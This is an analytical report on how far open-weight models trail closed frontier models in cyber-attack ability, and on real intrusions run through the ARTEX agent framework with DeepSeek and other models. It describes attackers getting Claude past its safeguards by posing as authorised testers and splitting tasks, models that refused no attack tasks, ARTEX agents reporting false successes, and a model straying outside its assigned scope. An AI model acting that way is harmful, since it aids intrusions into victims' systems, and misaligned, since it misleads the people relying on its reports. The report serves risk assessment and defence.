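CAISI reports the share of milestones a model reaches, which differs from the share of flaws it fully exploits. Suppose all 16 milestones apply to each of the 41 flaws. A model that reaches six milestones on every flaw scores 37.5% without ever taking control of V8. A model that reaches all 16 on 15 flaws and none on the others would be much more useful to an attacker, but it scores slightly lower, at 36.6%.

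In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, with three tries at each. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when run through OpenAI's own coding tool. GLM-5.1 gained limited control of memory on three flaws, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gained none on any flaw.

### An attack on a simulated company

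UK AISI's "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can sustain a long attack. Experts built a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with a 32-step attack path through it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run.

Testers report the average step that a model reaches over ten runs and the number of runs it completes. The steps differ in difficulty, so getting halfway doesn't mean that a model has half the ability of one that finishes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the stopping point also doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

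Mythos Preview completed the path in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly reaching the end on average, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.

UK AISI also uses 70 short tasks that each test a narrower skill. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest eight usually require an expert with ten or more years of experience.

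### Points and months

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, using a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the same results. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves half its tasks has odds of 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 0.1, and its chance of success is

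0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

The same 400 points change the success rate much less on easy tasks. If one model solves 99% of them, its odds are 99 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 9.9 to 1 and still solves 91%. Two models can therefore score almost the same on an easy benchmark even though one is far better at hard tasks.

CAISI and UK AISI also express gaps as a lag. They find an earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. A lag is easy to understand, but it depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose the best closed models gain 50 points a month, and an open-weight model is 200 points behind, which is a lag of four months. If the leaders then gain 300 points in a single month, the same open-weight model is 500 points behind, but its lag has grown only to five months. (The numbers are invented.)

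A similar jump happened in April 2026. In February, UK AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, so a model four months behind them would have had a larger gap to close.

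### DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2

For its first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, CAISI tested models on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. If the puzzles were all equally hard, that gap would be about 250 points on CAISI's scale.

CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated that its overall ability was about eight months behind the American frontier. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before V4-Pro. But on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best models for cyber attack even when it was new. V4-Pro seems to have had many of the skills of a good closed model but not the ability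 to combine them.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI judged its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and UK AISI independently found the same on its short tasks. The leading American models were well ahead, though which one scored highest depended on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the ExploitBench milestones, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%.

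On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI judged that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI concluded from the two kinds of test that leading open-weight models trail in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released from January to September 2025.

The evidence that there is a lag is stronger than the evidence that it is narrowing, because UK AISI had not published the 2025 tests and the new estimate is based on two models. UK AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

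### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It also reached 32% of the ExploitBench milestones, but it did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on 20 on average.

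K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. This proves that K3 can do it, but its reliability is uncertain because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone first gives it access to the network and directs it to attack.

"K3 can't build exploits" would be a poor summary of these two results, because an intruder in a badly maintained network can often use old security mistakes instead of finding a new way to break a modern browser. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and they calculated its place on CAISI's scale from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

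The joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4% in the same month. CAISI's figure has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the 24% has a similar one, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

Differences in the set-up may explain it. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, UK AISI's software for running such tests, and sent the models automatic reminders while they worked. In Lee and Brumley's tests, Kimi K2.6 gained limited control of memory on three flaws with such reminders and none without them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight with them and 16 without. A difference of two or three points between ExploitBench scores from different set-ups therefore means little.

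### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and withheld the weights for two more weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage. Z.ai says that cyber ability developed faster than it expected and calls it "emergent". The word overstates this a little because, according to Axios, the company had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Perhaps Z.ai was surprised by how far the skill carried over from finding flaws to exploiting them.

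Z.ai advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. CyberGym covers 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, but a model only has to make the software crash to pass, so the ExploitBench results are more informative about what an attacker could do.

In its assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

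On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded from a test of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When the institute repeated the test with GLM-5.3, the model at first scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grader for 32 of the 41 flaws.

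The fault lay at least partly in the settings. The test software was not properly passing the model's earlier reasoning back to it. After the institute changed three settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight flaws and achieved code execution on seven of them, while GLM-5.2 did not reach the top level on any. The institute couldn't tell which of the three changes mattered most. A low score is more reliable if the tester checked for this kind of failure.

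Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 points in the institute's test, lower than GLM-5.3. That comparison is much less certain than the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, because the institute re-ran only the two GLM models under the new settings and took Opus's score from the earlier round. As percentages, GLM-5.3's scores were 52% in the Japanese test and 54% in Z.ai's own. CAISI measured about 61%, but it took the best of three tries at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed one. Z.ai's result largely agrees with those of the two governments' tests.

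Besides ExploitBench, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. With so few successes, the difference between the two GLM models could be due to chance. If they were equally able, one of them would still get all four successes about one time in eight. The result is more convincing alongside the ExploitBench scores.

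Anthropic also had researchers look for unknown flaws with GLM-5.3's help, and they found exploitable ones in a browser's JavaScript engine, in graphics and wireless drivers, and in the software of network devices. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information to build an exploit for a recently disclosed Chrome flaw. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. These experiments show what the models can do when specialists direct them, but not how often an attempt succeeds or how much the models would help a beginner.

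Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, which Irregular says is the best result it has seen from an open-weight model. The model had to move across several simulated machines and repair its own tools. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

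OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. The tests were not identical, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating a lag, but the difference in scores is large.

| Published | Tester | Model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
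| September 2025 | CAISI, in TechRepublic | DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 74% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 21.4% on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 on short tasks | Opus 4.5 was 5 months older |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 on average, code execution on 0 of 41 flaws | Best US models: step 28.5, 20 of 41 flaws |
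| September 2026 | CAISI, in 日本時事新聞 | GLM-5.3 | About 61% on ExploitBench, best of three tries | – |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Code execution in 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| October 2026 | Irregular, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |
| October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, in 日本時事新聞 | GLM-5.3 | 52% on ExploitBench, one try | Opus 4.8: 33%, under earlier settings |

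### Level with Mythos Preview and four months behind

The claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview comes mainly from Anthropic's run of ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12.2%, and Mythos Preview in 56, or 13.7%. The gap is 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

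or 2.3 points. The gap is well within sampling error, and the data fit anything from a lead of about 3 points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 for Mythos Preview.

The attempts were almost certainly not independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each, and a model that fails to exploit a flaw once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts at a flaw end the same way, each model has only 41 independent results and the standard error rises to 7.4 points. Comparing the models flaw by flaw could make the estimate more precise, but the two totals aren't enough for that.

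Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's set-up seems to have made the test harder for Mythos Preview, perhaps by allowing less time or fewer messages. The model succeeded in 13.7% of its attempts in Anthropic's run, compared with more than a fifth in Lee and Brumley's test, where it succeeded on 18 flaws, typically in two of three tries. Tight limits can make two models look alike, because neither gets far enough for the better one to show its advantage. The result therefore shows no detectable difference on this test, which is weaker than showing that the models are equal.

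Even if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, that would be consistent with CAISI's estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so GLM-5.3 would still be about four months behind. By then, American companies had moved on to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

ExploitBench, which gives the model one flaw and the patch that repaired it, is also the kind of test on which the Chinese models look best. V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 all did worse relative to American models on the long attacks set by UK AISI and Irregular, where the model has to find its own way from machine to machine. A criminal who wants help with one exploit may therefore find little difference between GLM-5.3 and a model from April, but would notice a difference when relying on the model for the whole intrusion.

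### What the simulated targets leave out

No one defends the networks in these tests. "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Its designers also made sure that the network could be fully compromised, which may not be true of a well-run one. K3's single completion therefore doesn't show that it could break into a bank whose staff monitor the network overnight, though it is better evidence of a risk to a small firm whose only technician works during the day.

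ExploitBench runs V8 by itself. In a real browser, other barriers separate V8 from the rest of the computer, so an exploit that takes control of V8 in the test would not be enough to take over somebody's laptop.

Memorization is a problem for every test that uses public software. The 41 V8 flaws are known, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of them or even exploits for them. Irregular checked for memorization in a separate exercise, in which testers had planted flaws in open-source code. Pogorelec writes that memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change without working out why it is dangerous.

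Irregular saw this in closed models too, so it doesn't necessarily favor the Chinese ones. It makes all the scores less reliable for predicting how a model would do with private code. But a criminal who attacks widely used public software benefits from a model's memory as much as from its reasoning.

The tests also understate what a determined attacker could do with the Chinese models, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. An attacker with a particular target can supply better tools and keep changing the instructions until an attack works.

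CAISI's ability scores for the American models also come from versions that have no system-level filters and aren't available to the public. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 refused none of the exploit-building or attack tasks that CAISI and Irregular gave them. For a criminal who can't get past Claude's filters, a Chinese model may therefore already be the best tool available, despite Claude's four-month lead.

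Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which would be a serious objection if its test were the only one. But the Japanese institute has no rival model to sell, and Z.ai had little reason to help Anthropic when it published scores in the fifties. The comparison with Mythos Preview is the weakest evidence, because Anthropic built Mythos Preview and tested both models itself.

### The price of an attempt

The Chinese models' low prices matter more for cyber attacks than for most other misuse, because an attacker can try again after a failure and check automatically whether an exploit worked. At list prices, a full run of "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

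An attacker could therefore buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro fails by chance, since some would succeed, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step because it doesn't know how to go on. V4-Pro's results on the long attacks look more like the second case.

On 23 November 2026, the Israeli company A Security published a cost comparison that was even more favourable to DeepSeek. It tested models inside its own automated attack system, on web applications that it had generated for the test and planted with flaws. This improves on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" because the applications could not have been in any model's training data and had some realistic defences. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run at $0.81 per confirmed finding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. GLM-5.3 found 86% at $10.49. The five closed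 models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per finding.

The gap between 93% and 86% is only one flaw per application, since each application had 14 flaws and the two scores equal 13 and 12 of them. A Security ran each model only three times. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also found 86% per run. The test didn't include Claude.

The cost gap between V4.1-Flash and the other models is too large for one flaw to explain, but A Security's figures leave out the cost of discovering where to look, browsing and coordinating the agents. A Security also priced GLM-5.3 at list rates and the other models at what it had paid. It builds such attack systems, so it has an interest in showing that they work well with cheap models. The result gives buyers a good reason to try V4.1-Flash on their own applications, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has overtaken the American models at hacking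 in general.

### The same skill in defence

Defenders also need most of the abilities that A Security measured. A company that can find the flaws in its own web shop for a few dollars can fix them before somebody else finds them. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie presented GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Fasano and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the release, agree that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems.

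Open weights let a hospital or a power company check its own source code without sending it to an outside provider, which is an advantage for defence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence. A security firm can therefore also build the model into its own product. Small firms that Anthropic or OpenAI would never have chosen for their restricted programmes can use it on the same terms as large ones.

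V4.1-Flash reported findings outside its assigned area on at least 4.5% of the leads that A Security gave it, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. This wouldn't matter to a criminal, but it is a risk for defenders who let the model work unsupervised. A company that has permission to test one system and accidentally attacks another could be in legal trouble.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare if the makers of the leading closed models share those models with them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. But finding a flaw protects users only after the software's owner has written a patch and they have installed it, and four months is a short time to do both for much of the world's software.

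After the patch comes out, the time is much shorter. If a small open-weight model can turn public information about a flaw into an exploit within a working day for about $20, an organisation that installs patches once a month is exposed for most of that month. ExploitBench tests exactly this skill, so this exposure is the most practical consequence of its results.

Few organisations can install every security update at once, so the Japanese institute suggests using the benchmark results to decide which flaws to fix first. A flaw moves up the list if an open-weight model has exploited it in tests and the organisation runs the affected version on a machine that outsiders can reach. A flaw shouldn't drop to the bottom just because no model has exploited it yet. The suggestion is sensible, but the institute has not tested whether it leads to better decisions than the severity ratings that security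 teams already use.

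## Looking for attacks in which these models were used

Only real break-ins can show whether attackers use a model, since tests show just what it could do for them. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike published two reports on attackers who relied mainly on DeepSeek models. One attacker stole customers' data from South Korean financial firms. The other, a spying group that CrowdStrike links to China, targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

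### How investigators identify the model

A victim's computers may record the attacker's commands, but a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Speed can show that an attack was automated. Google's researchers saw one attack sequence produce 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Attack software can also leave its name on the victim's disk, but neither the name nor the speed shows which model was used.

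Both of CrowdStrike's cases involved ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after the reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user chooses one. It gives that model a command line, a shared record of what the agents have discovered, and a planner that divides the intrusion into tasks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that work with it.

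Investigators usually need the attacker's files or the model provider's records to identify which model was used. CrowdStrike got the files in both cases because the attackers were careless. The spying group's control server exposed its transcripts from time to time, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The Korean attacker's folders had been open to the internet since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. A more careful attacker might have left traces of ARTEX without revealing which model it ran on.

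Recovered logs can also be misleading about which model an attacker used. The Korean attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can send requests to other companies' models. Another company's model may therefore have answered when, according to press reports, the attacker "asked Claude" where to sell stolen Korean data.

A provider can sometimes discover an attack from its customers' prompts before the victim does. An attacker who runs downloaded weights on a private machine sends no prompts to a provider and can delete the local logs. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that hackers like open-weight models partly because they can run them locally. Known cases therefore undercount attacks that use locally run models.

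Provider records can also point to the wrong person. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that decoy machines Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys for AI services, then using the keys to pay for more thefts. The provider's records would show the name of the customer whose key was stolen.

A scan of the internet gives a rough idea of how much investigators miss. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the security company Censys detected 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control panel. About 650 are in two blocks of identical hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Some surely belong to legitimate testers. But 155 of the 1,465 also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat, and the scan can't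 detect panels that their owners have hidden. Even if one criminal runs several machines, investigators have probably described only a small part of the activity.

### The South Korean banks

On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked a set of servers to the theft of data from South Korean financial institutions. The attacker's ARTEX installation relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. The attacker entered one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and another through a mobile work system for employees. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. The FBI puts the total at about 67,000 people.

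Korean officials were more cautious about AI's role in the attacks. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet on 6 October that there were signs of AI in some of the attacks, and that a government official told the news agency AFP that the use of ARTEX was "highly likely". Investigators later said they suspected a combination of ARTEX and several models, including DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call the breaches "an early warning", but they rely on public reports, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

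The evidence about which model was used is much stronger than the evidence about who used it. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, based on the Chinese prompts and the choice of ARTEX. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned against blaming China just because the attacker used a Chinese-language tool, which anyone in the world can download.

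The attacker asked for help with a résumé that presented the campaign's results. It gave an age of 26, but a birth date given earlier in the same session would make the person 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). By then, police had found 28 internet addresses, most of which hid the attacker's tracks. Logpresso, a security company in Seoul, connected a Telegram account from the files to a Chinese group that knocks websites offline for paying clients. Logpresso cautioned that the link doesn't prove who carried out the thefts, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*.

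The model probably sped up the attacks. Lim said human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on so many banks. It is less clear that the attacker needed a model to break in. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and targeted supporting systems with weaker security, which a skilled person could presumably have broken into one at a time.

The attacker could probably have used another model. ARTEX accepts most models, and the attacker already had access to GLM-5.3 and the American Grok 4.6. The attacker's folders were open before DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, so the operation may have begun with a different model or without one.

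The attacker doesn't seem to have chosen DeepSeek for its open weights, at least not directly. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached the model through a proxy or a reseller rather than running it privately. If a reseller was hosting a downloaded copy, the attacker still benefited from the open weights, because the copy would have come without DeepSeek's filters. A thief working alone could plausibly have chosen the model for its low price, but the attacker's actual reasons are unknown.

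### The campaign in 14 countries

CrowdStrike's second report, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, came out on 29 October 2026. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a group that has spied on governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX server directed attacks on foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers in several regions. The server ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

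The group targeted more than 200 organisations in this campaign. CrowdStrike's report confirms activity inside nine of them, where the group installed a backdoor (here, ordinary spying software that lets an intruder return). The company then told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the main press account cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

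CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against such attacks. In one transcript, the operator tells the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection, which is good advertising for the company. That doesn't make the transcript false, since a spy would have good reason to look for unprotected machines.

In the transcripts, a person writing in Chinese chooses the goals and steps in at decision points. Much of the attack depended on old mistakes and leaks. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the body's mail server. The export contained keys that the owners had probably never changed, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the techniques as familiar.

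ARTEX increased how much one operator could do. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may achieve nothing, because researchers at Check Point, another security company, found that ARTEX agents still fail and report successes that never happened. DeepSeek therefore probably affected the number of targets more than whether any particular ministry was breached. Again, another model could probably have done the work, since an unidentified one did some of it.

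The price can be estimated. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion input tokens. CrowdStrike's published findings name DeepSeek without a version in the accounts above, but if it was V4.1-Flash at the off-peak list price, the input cost at most

1,400 million × $0.15 per million = $210

Kimi K3, at $3 per million tokens, would have cost $4,200 for the same input. Both figures are upper limits on the input cost, because agents repeatedly send the same text and providers charge far less for repeats. Neither figure includes the model's answers. Check Point found that large ARTEX attacks cost a few hundred dollars, which fits the lower figure.

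Low prices matter most for attacks on many targets at once. A price of $4,200 would hardly deter a government that wants a foreign ministry's mail. But attacking 200 targets of that size would cost $840,000 at the higher price and $42,000 at the lower one. A small criminal group could not afford $840,000 or risk spending it on attacks that fail.

The FBI says that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, are the most common on the attacker-run ARTEX systems that analysts have examined. It attributes this to their ability, their fairly low cost and their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. It doesn't list open weights as a reason. The finding is limited because people who choose a Chinese-language tool such as ARTEX may favour Chinese models anyway. The FBI also groups the American Grok with "open-source or Chinese-origin models",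 so it isn't clear exactly what it counted.

### Cases with weaker evidence about the model

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported in August 2026 that it had scripts and logs of Chinese state-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek. One group used it to write exploit code, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Another attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek, and a third collected 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a company's domains. An ordinary script could have done the third group's work, but exploit code is harder to write, so the choice of model could have made a difference to the first group.

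TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers also want Western models but find their safeguards harder to get around. His colleagues mentioned low running costs and the ability to customise DeepSeek, an advantage of open weights. They had not seen an attack with Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive. Price and openness may therefore have influenced these groups' choice of model, along with weak refusals.

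TeamT5 also says state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI. That doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since the groups might have received new orders or more staff. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole increase to DeepSeek in an AI-generated summary, although TeamT5 had said it couldn't always identify the model.

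In the third prominent ARTEX case, Microsoft blamed a different China-aligned group, Storm-0940, for attacks on customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. Arghire (2026) reports in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* that the hackers gained privileged access to some environments. iTnews names the tool but no model, so the case shouldn't count as evidence about DeepSeek. The group made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which requires automation but not a language model.

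The FBI's alert of 13 November said that this compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts at organisations. Six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced text that refers to attempted sign-ins instead. An attempted sign-in may be only a wrong password, so anyone who repeats the first version could be reporting thousands of failed attempts as breaches.

### Attacks with American models

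Attackers had used an American model for similar work a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack allegedly carried out by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* calls it the first AI-orchestrated cyberattack. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a few. The operators told Claude it was doing authorised security tests and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did most of the work, though some of the passwords it reported finding were useless.

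Claude let a few people attack many targets in this campaign, much as DeepSeek did for Vapor Panda. A DeepSeek model could evidently have done similar work by October 2026, but might not have in September 2025, when V3.1 scored far below GPT-5 on CAISI's security puzzles. Claude has neither a low price nor open weights, so these can't explain why the attackers chose it. Closed weights allowed Anthropic to notice the campaign, close the accounts and warn victims, although they didn't prevent the attacks.

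Other cases are less dramatic. In July 2025, North Korea's Kimsuky group used ChatGPT to make photos for a forged South Korean military ID, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* (2025). Many image generators could have produced them. North Koreans also used Claude to get remote jobs at large American technology companies. For that, fluent help over a long period probably mattered more than any particular model. In 2026, according to NDTV, one group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a seller of hacking software asked ChatGPT about decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages.

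| Case | Model | How investigators know | How the attacker reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimsuky, July 2025 | ChatGPT | A security company traced the forged photos | OpenAI's service |
| Campaign that Anthropic reported, November 2025 | Claude | The provider's records | Anthropic's service |
| Groups that TeamT5 reported, August 2026 | DeepSeek, in one case only "likely" | Scripts and logs | – |
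| South Korean banks, September–October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | The attacker's open folders | Probably a proxy or reseller |
| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | – | – | – |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | Transcripts from an exposed server | – |

None of these rows shows an attacker running downloaded weights on a private machine. The nearest case is a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky described in November. According to Help Net Security, the model ran on the attackers' own server. Perhaps few attackers run models privately because using a reseller is easier, but investigators are also least likely to see private use.

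### Why a count of cases can't rank the models

The number of known cases depends on how many attackers use a model and on how often investigators find out. Suppose attackers use a closed model in 200 attacks and its provider discovers half of them. They use an open-weight model on private machines in 1,000 attacks, of which investigators discover 2%. The public then knows of 100 attacks with the closed model and 20 with the open one, although the open one took part in five times as many. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.)

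A company that looks hard for abuse and publishes what it finds makes its own model look worse. We know about attacks that used Claude largely because of Anthropic's reports. DeepSeek did not respond when journalists asked about TeamT5's findings, and the cases involving its models come from outsiders who happened to obtain the logs.

Even a perfect count would need to be adjusted for how many people use each model, because a model with ten times as many users may appear in more attacks without being more useful to a criminal. Cases also differ in size. A database could record Vapor Panda's campaign as one incident, the same as a single forged ID photo, or as nine confirmed intrusions, about 140 likely ones or more than 200 targets.

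A rising count is hard to interpret for similar reasons. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it saw roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. Attackers were probably using agents more, because ARTEX was spreading. But CrowdStrike had also just learned what traces ARTEX leaves, so part of the increase may be due to better detection.

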